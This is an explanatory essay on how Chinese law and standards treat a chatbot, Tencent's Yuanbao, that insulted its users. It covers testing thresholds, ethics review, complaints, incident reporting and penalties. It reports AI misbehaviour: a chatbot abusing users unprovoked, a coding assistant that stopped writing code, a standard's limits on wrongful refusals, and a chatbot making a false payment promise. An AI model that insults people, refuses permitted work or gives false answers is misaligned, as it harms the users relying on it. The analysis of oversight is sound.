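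These definitions still help to interpret the 2023 Interim Measures. Article 4(5) does not specify whether "reliable" means more than "accurate", but the standard connects reliability with helpfulness. On that reading, telling Jianghan to find a plugin would count as unreliable even if the advice was sound. The standard is voluntary, so it cannot settle what the binding rule means, but a regulator could cite it as evidence of how the government's own experts understand "reliable".

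The standard favours Tencent on another disputed word, "stable". Article 13 requires services to be stable, and the standard's section on stability covers backups, recovery plans and business continuity. It does not mention stable conduct in a conversation.

Refusals are the only kind of useless answer with a numerical limit. Under section 5.2, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to obtain illegal or unhealthy content, and "all other questions shall be answered". The provider builds two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so it can wrongly refuse up to 15 questions in a sample of 300.

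This limit discourages providers from making their models decline whenever in doubt. The questions that a model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, culture, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, occupation and health. They test only whether the model avoids sensitive subjects. A model could do well on all of these questions and still behave like the coding assistant in NDTV's report, which stopped writing code after an hour. That refusal would contradict the wording of section 5.2, but the recommended test would be unlikely to detect it.

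### What 1,000 tests can find

The main threshold is a 90% pass rate in each of two rounds. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and judge the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 questions again and judge those answers with software. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks.

The pass rate allows one bad answer in ten, which is less lax than it sounds. The questions mostly concern risky subjects, so the model should fail far less often in ordinary use. The threshold also applies to the model's raw output, and a provider can add filters that stop many of the remaining failures from reaching users.

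Even so, the method is poorly suited to rare faults. Suppose a model abuses its user once in every 100,000 answers, and that tests are independent and equally likely to provoke the fault. The chance of seeing at least one case in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of the fault in a single answer, here 0.00001. For 1,000 tests, the result is about 1%, so about 99 out of 100 providers with this fault would miss it in a round of testing.

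The next table extends the calculation to other rates, using the service with 50 million replies a day from the earlier example.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests | Faulty replies per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 5 |

A service could therefore insult 500 people a day because of a fault that its tests would almost certainly have missed. A provider would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers. Software could generate and judge that many, but human reviewers could not check that many every time the model changed.

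The pass mark also means that a fault testers see may not change the result. A model that fails 5% of the questions will produce about 50 bad answers in 1,000, below the limit of 100. One unprovoked insult lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point. The standard also sets no minimum score for each risk. If a bank contains the minimum of 20 questions on A.4(a), a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. The model could fail all ten, lose one percentage point and still pass.

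Assuming that the tests are independent overstates how much the standard's testing can detect, because many questions in a bank are similar and 1,000 of them may cover fewer than 1,000 different situations. Even a very large bank of questions about subversion and discrimination might never trigger the fault if it appears only in ordinary work.

Testing longer conversations might detect more abuse. The standard requires testers to ask questions, but not to continue a conversation over several turns. Both Yuanbao insults came after several exchanges with the user. Testing 1,000 five-turn conversations would produce 5,000 answers, but if the rate of abuse stayed at one in 100,000 throughout, the chance of detection would rise only to about 5%.

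The gain would be much larger if repeated corrections made abuse more likely. Tencent has published no rates, so this example uses invented ones: one in 100,000 for a first answer and one in 1,000 after a fifth correction. A test of 1,000 single questions would then have about a 1% chance of producing abuse, while a test of 1,000 conversations that each reached a fifth correction would have about a 63% chance. Testers would find the fault by recreating the circumstances in which it occurs, such as a dissatisfied user repeatedly asking for changes.

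Multi-turn tests cost more and are harder to judge. The answers in a conversation depend on one another, and a reply that is acceptable on its own can be offensive in context. These tests would also need a different pass rule, because one insult in 1,000 conversations still gives a score of 99.9%. A provider that wanted to prevent another Yuanbao incident would have to investigate every case of unprovoked abuse, whatever the overall score. The standard does not require this before launch and relies partly on monitoring once the service is running.

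### Ethics review as a second check

In 2026, China also introduced advance scrutiny of AI research and development. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued the *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. Sources disagree about the date of issue. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives 20 March, Duan and colleagues give 2 April, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives 3 April.

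The measures were issued on 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, according to their text. The later dates refer to when they were made public. Duan and colleagues use the day of publication, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the ministry's announcement on 3 April. On any of these dates, the measures came too late to cover the two Yuanbao insults.

They cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The basic safety standard does not list dignity. Its inclusion here means that a chatbot project could need review because the product might degrade its users, even if it never endangered their health.

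Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that carry out AI activities are responsible for their own reviews and must set up an ethics committee. Geopolitechs interprets this duty as applying to all organisations that develop AI. Latham & Watkins limit it to those whose activities may pose ethical risks, which fits the scope of the measures better. The committee must include specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend a full review meeting. A small company without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre instead.

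The head of the project submits a risk assessment, an emergency plan, and a plan describing the algorithms, data sources, test methods and intended users. The committee normally decides within 30 days. It considers human well-being, fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, and control and trustworthiness. Under control and trustworthiness, it asks whether the system remains robust in open environments, in extreme situations and under interference, and whether users can guide it and intervene. These questions are much better suited to an erratic chatbot than a list of prohibited content is. Under accountability, the committee asks whether the logs record enough to trace what happened, which could help explain why a chatbot insulted a user.

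A committee could therefore ask how an assistant behaves after being corrected ten times, and refuse approval until the developers had tested it. But the measures don't set a question bank or a pass rate. They require the company to ensure the committee's independence, though its members may be colleagues of the people whose work they review and may hesitate to delay a profitable launch.

After a project is approved, its head must report changes in ethical risk. The committee reviews the project again, generally within 12 months, and can suspend or stop it. If these rules had applied in January 2026, Tencent's ethics committee might have considered Yuanbao's first insult weeks before the second, but only if somebody at Tencent had regarded one rude conversation as a change in ethical risk.

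Some systems also need a second review by outside experts. China Electronics News, in an explanation of the measures, lists the three kinds:

- human–machine systems that strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

The first category comes closest to covering hostile behaviour. Its Chinese term, *renji ronghe xitong*, suggests a fusion of human and machine, and it is unclear whether a chatbot on a phone qualifies. Duan and colleagues think a companion robot may fall directly into this category because of its psychological effects. An ordinary assistant such as Yuanbao more plausibly belongs in the second category, whose wording resembles that of Article 17. Its developer would then need expert review because of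 the assistant's possible influence on public opinion, and the experts might pay little attention to how it treats individual users.

For listed systems, the company's committee or service centre reviews the project first. Local authorities then form an expert panel, which replies within 30 days. For state-owned central enterprises, the responsible ministry forms the panel instead. Follow-up reviews generally take place at least every six months.

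Many chatbots may be exempt from this second stage. Under Article 26, a developer can skip the expert review if an existing registration, filing or approval procedure for generative AI already makes ethical compliance a condition or part of its supervision. It is unclear whether generative AI filing does this. The documents Guangzhou lists include no ethics report, although the assessment covers some of the same subjects, such as discrimination and privacy. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review during algorithm filing, but the measures contain no such requirement. If officials decide that an ordinary filing is enough, most chatbots will be exempt from expert review, and the 31 risks will remain the main external test. The exemption does not affect the company's own committee review.

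The measures also require organisations to register their committees and any listed projects on a national ethics platform and to submit annual reports, which the science ministry shares with other departments. These records do not provide a public history of failures. A report on a listed project could mention that a chatbot had abused its users, but the measures do not specifically require it.

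It is still unclear how strictly committees will apply the rules. In May the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected regions, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) listed emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. The ministry was still organising trials in several cities in late August, according to the Beijing News report *Industry Ministry Is Organising AI Ethics Reviews in Several Cities* (2026).

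## Making a complaint in China

Users take no part in testing or ethics review, but someone insulted by a chatbot can complain to the provider and then to the authorities. Jianghan is not known to have done either, and got his apology by posting the insults publicly. Users whose posts attract no attention have to rely on formal complaints.

### The provider's own channel

Article 15 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires providers to set up an easy-to-use complaints portal. They must publish their procedure and their time limit for responding, handle complaints promptly, and tell people the outcome.

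Unlike Article 14, Article 15 does not mention illegal content. Jianghan could therefore have complained that Yuanbao was rude, or that it was no help with his code, without showing that "get lost" was legally an insult. Article 15 also covers complaints from "the public", so someone defamed by a chatbot can complain even if they have never used it.

Article 15 sets no deadline beyond "promptly" and lets each provider choose its own response time. It does not entitle the user to an apology, a refund or an explanation of the fault. If Tencent replied to a complaint with "low-probability anomaly" and closed the file, it would arguably have met the requirement to give feedback on the outcome. An automatic message confirming receipt would not be enough, because it reports no outcome.

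The basic safety standard adds little to Article 15. Clause 6.4 recommends that providers accept complaints through at least one channel, such as telephone, email, an interactive window or text message. It also recommends that they set rules and a time limit for handling complaints, but does not suggest a length for the limit. The link with Article 15 dates from the 2023 draft of the technical document behind the standard. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matched that draft's provision on complaint channels to the article.

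Clause 6.5 is more useful for behavioural failures. It recommends that providers employ monitoring staff, whose duties include collecting and analysing third-party complaints, and use the findings to improve the quality and safety of the output. Since "quality" is broader than legality, a complaint about rudeness could lead to a change in the model, though the clause doesn't require the provider to tell the complainant about it.

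Neither text requires a complaint category for abusive or erratic behaviour, though under clause 4.2.2 providers should open a channel specifically for intellectual property complaints and update their policy in response to them. A provider could still comply with a form that has options for pornography, fraud and copyright, where an insulted user would have to choose "other" and describe what happened. The thumbs-down button under many chatbots' answers is a poor substitute for a complaint channel because it may only record a rating. A user who wants a reply is better off using the published channel and keeping a copy of what they send.

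When an app runs on another company's model, the user may not know which company is responsible. The app's operator is the obvious first choice for a complaint, because it controls the persona and the standing instructions. The user can also complain to the model's developer, because Article 15 does not restrict complaints to a provider's direct customers.

### Evidence to keep

A chatbot may never repeat an insult, even if the user enters the same words again, so the original conversation is the most important evidence. The user should save all of it, including their own prompts, because the provider will probably first ask whether they provoked the reply. A screen recording that scrolls through the whole exchange in the app is harder to fake than a cropped image.

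The date and time, account name, app version and model name will help the provider find the exchange in its logs. A paying subscriber should keep the receipt. A user complaining about a false answer also needs proof of the correct information, such as the university admissions page that Liang showed the chatbot.

A user who has lost a conversation can request a copy under Article 11 of the 2023 Interim Measures. Providers must deal promptly with people's requests to see or copy their personal information, which would often include a conversation linked to a user's account. The right probably does not cover the technical records that might explain why the model produced the insult. Asking early is sensible because providers may delete old records, and Article 11 also forbids them from illegally keeping records that identify a user.

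Trying to make the chatbot misbehave again is risky. Clause 6.5 recommends that providers announce a rule for suspending service to users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. A user who tests Yuanbao by repeatedly entering obscenities could lose access to the account and would give Tencent grounds to argue that the user caused the abuse.

### The right to complain to regulators

If the provider's answer is unsatisfactory, Article 18 gives users the right to complain to "the relevant departments in charge". This right is narrower than the one in Article 15 because it is limited to users who discover that a service does not comply with laws, administrative regulations or the Measures. A user who complains only about an insult therefore has to argue that it broke one of these rules, and it is doubtful that mild rudeness does.

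The user has a stronger argument if the provider handles the complaint badly. Under Article 15, a provider breaches the Measures if it has no complaints portal, publishes no response time or never reports the outcome. The user can complain about that under Article 18 whether or not the original insult was unlawful. The breach is also easier to prove, since a dated copy of an unanswered complaint may be enough. The benefit is probably modest, because the regulator might make the provider reply but not necessarily offer anything.

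Article 18 sets no deadline for a regulator to respond and does not require it to tell the user what it decided. Article 16 lists the departments that oversee generative AI, starting with the internet regulator and including those for industry, education and public security. The list is open-ended, but it does not name the market regulator, which handles consumer complaints. A consumer complaint therefore rests mainly on consumer law.

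Three public services take complaints, and they suit different problems:

| Route | What it accepts | Time limit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12377, the CAC's reporting centre | Illegal and harmful online information, including certain AI abuses | None in Article 18 | Action against the content or the service, or referral to the platform |
| 12315 complaint | A consumer's dispute with a business | Seven working days for an initial response; 45 working days for mediation under the 2019 rules | A settlement, or an end to mediation |
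| 12315 report | Evidence that a business broke market rules | Usually 15 working days to decide whether to open a case, with a possible extension of 15 | An investigation and perhaps a penalty, or no case |
| 12345, the local government line | Most non-emergency requests and complaints | Set locally | A reply from the department that receives the complaint |

### 12377 and online content

The CAC's reporting centre is the natural place to make an Article 18 complaint, but its list of AI abuses does not include hostility towards a user.

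The centre's general procedures look more promising. In May 2026 the CAC published a guide on reporting insults, defamation, privacy breaches and other violations of rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published guide to online reporting* (2026). A user insulted by a chatbot could rely on the word "insults". But Digital Policy Alert files the guide under platforms and user-generated content. The guide seems to have been written for posts by other people, and an official might not accept that it covers a chatbot's private reply.

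Removing the content, the usual response when it is unlawful, would not help the user much. Taking down a defamatory post stops other people from reading it, but only the user saw Yuanbao's reply, and deleting it could destroy the evidence. The user needs the provider to correct the model, which a procedure for removing posts may not address.

A report may also end up with the company it concerns. China's online reporting system handled 16.861 million reports in April 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026). The CAC's own centre handled 453,000 of these, local offices handled 487,000, and the major platforms handled the other 15.9 million or so, about 94%. Officials therefore dealt directly with only a small share. The figures do not show how often the CAC passes reports on, because many people may have complained to the platform in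 the first place.

### 12315 and consumer disputes

The 12315 line and website belong to the market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation. Its *Interim Measures for the Handling of Complaints and Reports Concerning Market Regulation* (2019) distinguish a complaint, in which a consumer asks officials to resolve a dispute with a business, from a report, in which anyone can provide evidence that a business broke market regulation law. If one letter contains both, officials must handle each part under its own procedure.

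A complaint must come from someone who bought or used goods, or received a service, for daily life. Liang's question about a university fits easily. Jianghan's coding session fits if the emoji feature was a hobby, but less well if he was working for an employer. The definition in the 2019 rules does not expressly require payment, so a free chatbot is not automatically excluded. A paying subscriber has a stronger case because they have a contract to rely on and a fee to recover.

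A report must concern a suspected breach of market regulation law. A misleading advertisement about what a chatbot can do would qualify, but a rude answer probably would not. The 2023 Interim Measures are mainly the CAC's responsibility, so a market official could reasonably refer the user to the CAC.

Revised rules replaced the 2019 version on 15 April 2026. Zhao Wenjun (2026) reported for Xinhua that they aim to stop people from abusing the system to extort money from businesses. Complainants must now provide their real identity and a factual basis for the claim. Officials will refuse a complaint if the person submits false material, uses someone else's name or refuses an identity check. Jianghan could no longer rely on a social media handle, and the saved conversation would become more important. Zhao does not mention any change to the time limits. The seven-day limit also appears in the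 consumer protection law, so it does not depend on the market regulator's rules.

The revision also affects small developers who sell chatbots through a larger platform. Responsibility for such a developer used to fall to officials where it actually operated, which was often hard to establish. It now falls to officials at the address the developer displays. If that address is missing or false, officials where the platform is based press the platform to meet its legal duties. Under the 2019 rules, complaints about a service that a company runs itself went to the county-level regulator where the company was registered, so a complaint about Yuanbao would have gone to Shenzhen wherever the user lived.

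Neighbourhood-level staff often handle complaints. Under a State Council regulation in force since 1 November 2026, local market supervision offices deal with complaints and reports, carry out routine food inspections and register small businesses, Xinhua reported. Officials with such a wide range of duties may have little experience of language models, but they need no technical knowledge to ask a company to apologise or refund a subscription.

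Consumers made 20.366 million complaints through the 12315 system in 2025, according to *More Than 26 Million Consumer Complaints and Reports Last Year* (Dai Xiaohe, 2026). That was 9.3% more than in 2024 and the first total above 20 million. Complaints about contracts rose by 40.3%. Complaints and reports about smart devices rose by 26.6% to 152,000, and people often objected that functions did not match the advertising. Dai gives no figure for generative AI, and the types of online report that GMT8 Press names are pornography, gambling, infringement and rumours. We therefore cannot tell from the national totals how many people have complained about abusive chatbots.

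### 12345 and the local government

Local governments run the 12345 line for general enquiries and complaints. Its staff, who do not regulate chatbots themselves, record the problem and pass it to a department, which replies to the caller. The line is useful for someone who cannot tell whether a chatbot's insult is a matter for the internet regulator or the market regulator, or who has heard nothing from either.

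Calling the line gives the user no new rights against the provider. If the call goes to the market regulator, the user faces the same questions about consumer status and market law as someone who dialled 12315. A clear request, such as "Tencent has not answered my complaint within its published time limit", is more likely to reach the right department than "an AI was rude to me".

### Where a complaint can stall

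Mediation works only if both sides agree. The Sanmenxia city government's *Administrative Reconsideration Decision No. 9* (2025) concerns a shopper who complained through 12315 about a product with an outdated standard and no water-efficiency label. According to the market regulator's local branch, the shop was willing to refund or replace the product but refused to pay the 1,000 yuan in compensation the shopper wanted. The branch ended the mediation three days after the complaint. A user of a free chatbot would be in a weaker position, because they have no purchase to refund and the provider can refuse to pay compensation for an insult.

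When officials accept a complaint, they can also raise false hopes, because they are committing only to trying to mediate and have not necessarily found a violation. In November 2025 a customer in Chongqing complained about an undercooked chicken meal that cost 26.9 yuan, and asked for a refund, 1,000 yuan in damages and an inspection of the restaurant. By the customer's account in the Changshou district government's *Administrative Reconsideration Decision No. 42* (2026), officials accepted the complaint three days later. After another month they ended the mediation, declined to open a case and suggested other legal channels. The customer thought this contradicted their decision to accept the complaint.

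The two procedures can get mixed up when one letter asks for both. In another case from Sanmenxia, a buyer reported a company over its pork dumplings in January 2025 and had heard nothing by 1 April about whether officials would open a case. According to the city government's *Administrative Reconsideration Decision No. 40* (2025), the buyer calculated that officials had at most 35 working days: 15 to decide, 15 for an extension and five to notify. The market regulator replied that it had registered the letter on the day it arrived and sent it to a district branch, which had tried to mediate. Mediation does not determine whether the company broke the law. Someone complaining about a chatbot should therefore request a remedy and an investigation separately, and ask for a decision on each.

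All three people applied for administrative reconsideration, in which a higher authority reviews an official decision. This can correct a procedural mistake, but it takes time. The Chongqing customer, whose dispute was over an inexpensive meal, applied on 11 February 2026, and on 24 April the district government extended its review by another 30 days.

Since March 2026, the market regulator has run a campaign against its own officials who ignore violations, fail to open cases, or enforce the rules roughly or arbitrarily. China.com.cn's *Market Regulator on Standardising Enforcement Involving Businesses* (2026) reports that the regulator had found 3,523 such problems by September. The figure combines inaction with heavy-handed enforcement, so it does not show how many complaints officials wrongly ignored. The regulator has also opened a platform where the public can report its enforcement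 staff.

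## Correcting the model, reporting the incident and facing penalties

A provider may learn of a bad answer from a complaint, a viral post or its own monitoring. Binding rules set out what the provider must do next if the answer is illegal content, but if it is only rude, erratic or wrong, most of the guidance is voluntary and the available penalties are weaker.

### Article 14 and the duty to correct

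Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities.

A provider can often block a phrase with a filter within hours, but the model remains just as likely to produce the same abuse in different words. Further training changes how likely the model is to give particular answers, but it takes longer and can alter unrelated behaviour, so the provider has to test the model again. Article 14 mentions training only as an example, so a provider could arguably comply by rewriting the model's standing instructions, if that stopped the problem.

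Article 14 sets no deadline beyond "promptly" and does not specify what the report must contain or when a provider counts as having "discovered" something. Tencent answered Jianghan's post the next day, so it knew about the insult by 3 January. It is harder to say when a company that leaves its complaints unread has discovered a problem, although that company would already be breaching Article 15, which requires it to handle complaints promptly.

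The second half of Article 14 covers people who use a chatbot for illegal activities. The provider must warn or restrict them, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. Only this half requires record-keeping, so Article 14 does not expressly require a provider to preserve a conversation in which its own model misbehaved. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, according to the text quoted in the Beijing police's penalty guidelines. Those logs record how the network ran and any security incidents, and might not include what the chatbot wrote.

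### The retraining deadline in the 2023 draft

The CAC's first version was stricter about bad answers. The April 2023 draft, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), differs from the final text in several ways that matter for behavioural failures:

| | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty to correct | Any output that does not meet the Measures, whether found in operation or reported by users | Illegal content that the provider discovers |
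| Correcting the model | Prevent a repeat within three months, through further training or similar methods | Correct the model through further training or similar methods, with no fixed deadline |
| Reporting the output to the authorities | No duty on the provider | Required |
| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, if the provider refuses to correct or the case is grave | None |

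The draft's duty to correct the model applied widely because its content rules were broad. Generated content had to be true and accurate, so the provider would have had to act within three months to prevent a repeat of the wrong answer Liang received about a campus. The draft also required providers to prevent harm to other people's physical and mental health. Jianghan could have relied on that clause without showing that the insult was illegal content, though he would still have had to argue that two rude replies were harmful.

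The three-month deadline would not necessarily have prevented Yuanbao's second insult. Counted from 2 January, it would have expired in early April, but the New Year obscenity appeared on 16 February. The draft required filtering and similar measures in the meantime, though a filter for the January wording would probably have missed a different obscenity inside a picture.

Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, welcomed the removal of the three-month limit, which they called controversial. The limit was in Article 15 of the draft, not Article 13 as they write, and it covered any output that fell short of the Measures, not only illegal content. The final Article 14 still contains the duty to stop generating illegal content, which they say the CAC deleted. The CAC also took ordinary falsehoods and other non-illegal failures out of the duty to retrain,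 so the change went beyond the relaxation of timing that their account suggests.

The CAC had a good practical reason to narrow the trigger. If a service sends 50 million replies a day and 1% contain a mistake, no company could retrain its model in response to each of the 500,000 faulty replies. But the CAC could have limited the duty to serious or repeated failures. Instead, it chose illegality as the test, which excludes even a frequent fault if the resulting answers are lawful.

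### If the insult is not illegal content

Tencent's duties under Article 14 therefore depend on the disputed classification of "get lost". If it is an illegal insult, Tencent had to correct the model and report to the authorities in January. If it is merely rude, Article 14 did not require Tencent to do anything, including the "optimisation" it promised.

The provider makes this classification first, and it has an interest in the outcome. If it reports the output under Article 14, it comes close to admitting that its service generated prohibited content, whereas if it apologises for a model "anomaly", it admits only a technical fault. It is unknown whether Tencent reported either insult to the authorities, and Article 14 does not require such reports to be public.

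For a procedure that covers lawful but unreliable answers, a company has to turn to the voluntary texts.

### Monitoring and retraining under the basic safety standard

Clause 5.3 of the basic safety standard covers monitoring a model in service. Its first part recommends continuously monitoring what users type to prevent malicious attacks, such as attempts to steal data or override the model's instructions. That would not have helped Jianghan, whose prompts were ordinary coding requests.

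The second part is more useful. Providers should regularly monitor and evaluate the model and have emergency measures in place. When they find a safety issue, they should deal with it promptly and improve the model through targeted training. The standard names two methods. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model's better answers receive higher scores, which makes similar answers more likely. To correct Yuanbao, developers could use either method on long coding sessions in which a dissatisfied user keeps asking for changes.

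Clause 5.3 has a wider trigger than Article 14 because a "safety issue" need not be illegal. Appendix A, for example, lists harm to mental health. But the clause does not define the term, and a provider could decide that a rude reply is a quality issue instead. Clause 6.5 would still apply, since it covers both quality and safety.

Under clause 5.4, a provider should have a safety strategy for updates and a mechanism for repeating its in-house safety assessment after important ones. The standard also suggests re-testing with the risk question bank whenever the provider optimises the model. This protects against a repair that makes something else worse, such as by making the model so agreeable that it accepts false statements. To check that the insults had stopped, though, the provider would need to add the failed conversation to its tests and repeat it many times, with variations, after each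 update.

### Grading the insult under the emergency response guide

The emergency response guide sets out a fuller procedure for both providers and the departments that respond to incidents. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, adopted it on 15 September 2025 to support the 2023 Interim Measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

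The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, as MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) traces the categories to GB/T 20986-2023, a general national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. The scheme therefore predates the guide and was not designed around chatbot conversations.

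Yuanbao's insult fits best as a content incident because, by Tencent's account, it was not a cyberattack, and nobody has reported a data leak. Even that category is uncertain because, as under Article 14, a provider might not regard a rude but lawful reply as a breach of content security.

If the insult is an incident, the next step is to grade it. The December 2024 draft of the guide had four levels, which Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security* translates as particularly severe (level 1), severe, moderate and general. The grade depends on the importance of the affected service and data, the business losses and the social harm.

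The January insult would most plausibly be graded level 4. Yuanbao has enough users to count as an important service, which favours a higher grade, but the other factors weigh strongly against one. The insult consisted of two replies to one person, with no known loss of data or interruption of business, and the social harm was mostly embarrassment for Tencent. The New Year obscenity was cruder but also reached one user, so it belongs at the same level. A fault that made the chatbot abuse thousands of people in an afternoon, or send hostile replies to users in a mental health crisis, could reach level 3 or above because the social harm would be much greater.

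Incidents at level 3 and above call for an immediate report, and lower ones, such as level 4, for a routine report. If the insult counts as a level 4 incident, the voluntary guide goes further than the binding Article 14, which doesn't require reports of lawful content.

The guide also divides the response into four stages, which show what careful handling of the January insult could have involved:

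1. **Preparation.** Before any incident, the provider writes plans for different types and levels of incident, forms a response team, and trains it through drills. It also maintains keyword libraries and a knowledge base of known risks. A plan for unprovoked abuse would say who has the authority to restrict the model.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** The provider analyses data from the service and sets automatic alerts. An alert for abusive language in the model's own replies could have found the insult before Jianghan posted it. It is unknown whether Tencent had one.
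3. **Response.** The team assesses the incident, activates the plan, investigates, fixes the problem and tests the service before returning it to normal. In Yuanbao's case, this would mean finding out whether other users had received similar replies.
4. **Review and improvement.** The provider evaluates its response and records what it has learned. Tencent had 45 days for this between the two insults. A review that treated the first as a problem of long, frustrating conversations, and not only of code, might have led testers to try image requests as well.

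### Reporting a cybersecurity incident

China also has binding rules on reporting serious cybersecurity incidents. The CAC issued them on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November, two months before Jianghan's post. They apply to network operators, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which includes Tencent.

The CAC's published answers to reporters on the reporting measures (2025) define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and business applications in it, and that also has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be, for example, an attack, a human action, a software defect or a natural disaster. The English version of the definition in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* leaves out business applications.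 This omission matters because a chatbot is a business application, and a defect that makes it abusive could be said to harm it even if the network runs perfectly.

Jianghan's insult could therefore meet the first part of the definition. It would probably fail the second, since two rude messages to one user hardly affect society or the economy. Even if it passed both, the provider would have to report only incidents in the top three of four levels. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) gives the main thresholds, any one of which can be enough:

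| Level | Interruption of critical infrastructure | People whose personal information is lost | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 6 hours overall, or 24 hours for main functions | 100 million | 100 million yuan |
| Major | 1 hour overall, or 3 hours for main functions | 10 million | 20 million yuan |
| Relatively major | 10 minutes overall, or 30 minutes for main functions | 1 million | 5 million yuan |
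| Ordinary | Below these thresholds, but still some threat to security, society or the economy | Below 1 million | Below 5 million yuan |

English-language sources use these names inconsistently. Mayer Brown uses "major" for the second-highest level, while Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025) uses it for the third-highest, the lowest level that companies must report.

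Yuanbao's insults fell far below the threshold for reporting. The service stayed online, there is no known loss of personal information, and an apology costs much less than 5 million yuan. At most, each insult was an ordinary incident, which these measures do not require a company to report. The levels also include broader tests of harm to national security and the public interest, but a private insult would be hard to fit within them.

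Other behavioural failures could also trigger the duty to report. The chatbot that promised Liang 100,000 yuan would cause a loss of 5 million yuan if it made the same promise to 50 people and the company had to pay them all. An erratic model that mixed up its users' conversations could expose the personal information of more than a million people. In both examples, the duty would arise from the financial loss or the exposed data, regardless of how strangely the chatbot behaved.

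The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the operator. Operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems that the country depends on, have one hour to report to the police and the department that protects the system. Central government bodies have two hours. Everyone else has four hours to notify the provincial CAC office, which for Tencent would normally be the one in Guangdong. According to Bird & Bird, the time runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident. For incidents at the two highest levels, the provincial office must then inform the national CAC within an hour.

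Four hours is rarely enough to explain why a model failed, so the operator can first report the basic facts, such as the systems involved, the time, the incident's level and the measures taken. It can add the cause and how the incident is likely to develop later. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it must submit a full account of the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what it has corrected. This account is close to the explanation that Tencent's users never received, but the operator has to send it only to the authorities.

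An operator that reports on time, follows its emergency plan and limits the damage may receive a lighter penalty or none. One that conceals an incident or reports it late faces a heavier penalty if serious harm results. The CAC also accepts reports from individuals through its 12387 hotline and website. The number is easily confused with 12377, the hotline for harmful content.

Some industries may face stricter rules. Fan Qianchan (2026) reported for Caixin that financial regulators were planning to make institutions hold staff accountable for causing a relatively major incident through mismanagement, or for concealing one. If a bank's customer service chatbot caused large losses, the bank would have to consider such rules as well as the CAC's.

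### Inspections and regulatory interviews

Officials can learn about a fault through inspections as well as from a provider's own reports. Article 19 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections by the responsible departments. Providers must explain matters such as the sources and types of their training data, the rules for labelling it and how their algorithms work, and must give any necessary technical and data support.

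"Necessary" support is broad enough to include conversation logs, though the article does not mention them. Officials could therefore obtain the internal evidence needed for a finding under Article 4(5), such as how often Yuanbao had insulted other users. However, Article 19 requires inspectors to keep commercial secrets and personal information confidential, so the user might never learn the result.

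The police can also inspect network operators and companies that handle data or personal information, under new rules in force since 1 October 2026, as Xinhua reported when the Ministry of Public Security issued them. Police can check online or on site whether a company has met its legal duties on cyberspace security, and can respond by pressing for corrections, sending an official advisory letter or imposing a penalty. A rude chatbot reply would matter to them mainly as a sign of another problem, such as a hacked system.

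Officials can also summon a company for a regulatory interview (*yuetan*), where they typically tell its managers what is wrong and what they expect the company to change. Interviews suit behavioural failures well because officials can press for a fix without first deciding whether "get lost" is illegal content. But when an interview leaves no public record, other providers cannot learn from the case.

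### Penalties under Article 21 and the Cybersecurity Law

Under Article 21 of the 2023 Interim Measures, if another law or administrative regulation already punishes a provider's conduct, officials apply that law or regulation. The article names the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If no other law or regulation applies, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or set a deadline for correcting the problem. They must order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious.

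An insult that breaches only the duty to improve reliability is more likely to fall under the second route, which includes no fine. The draft would have allowed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan in grave cases or after a refusal to correct, a small sum for Tencent but one that might have mattered to a start-up. In the final text, the next penalty after a correction order is suspension of the service. Suspending an assistant with millions of users over two rude replies would be disproportionate, so a provider that apologises and promises a repair has little to fear from Article 21.

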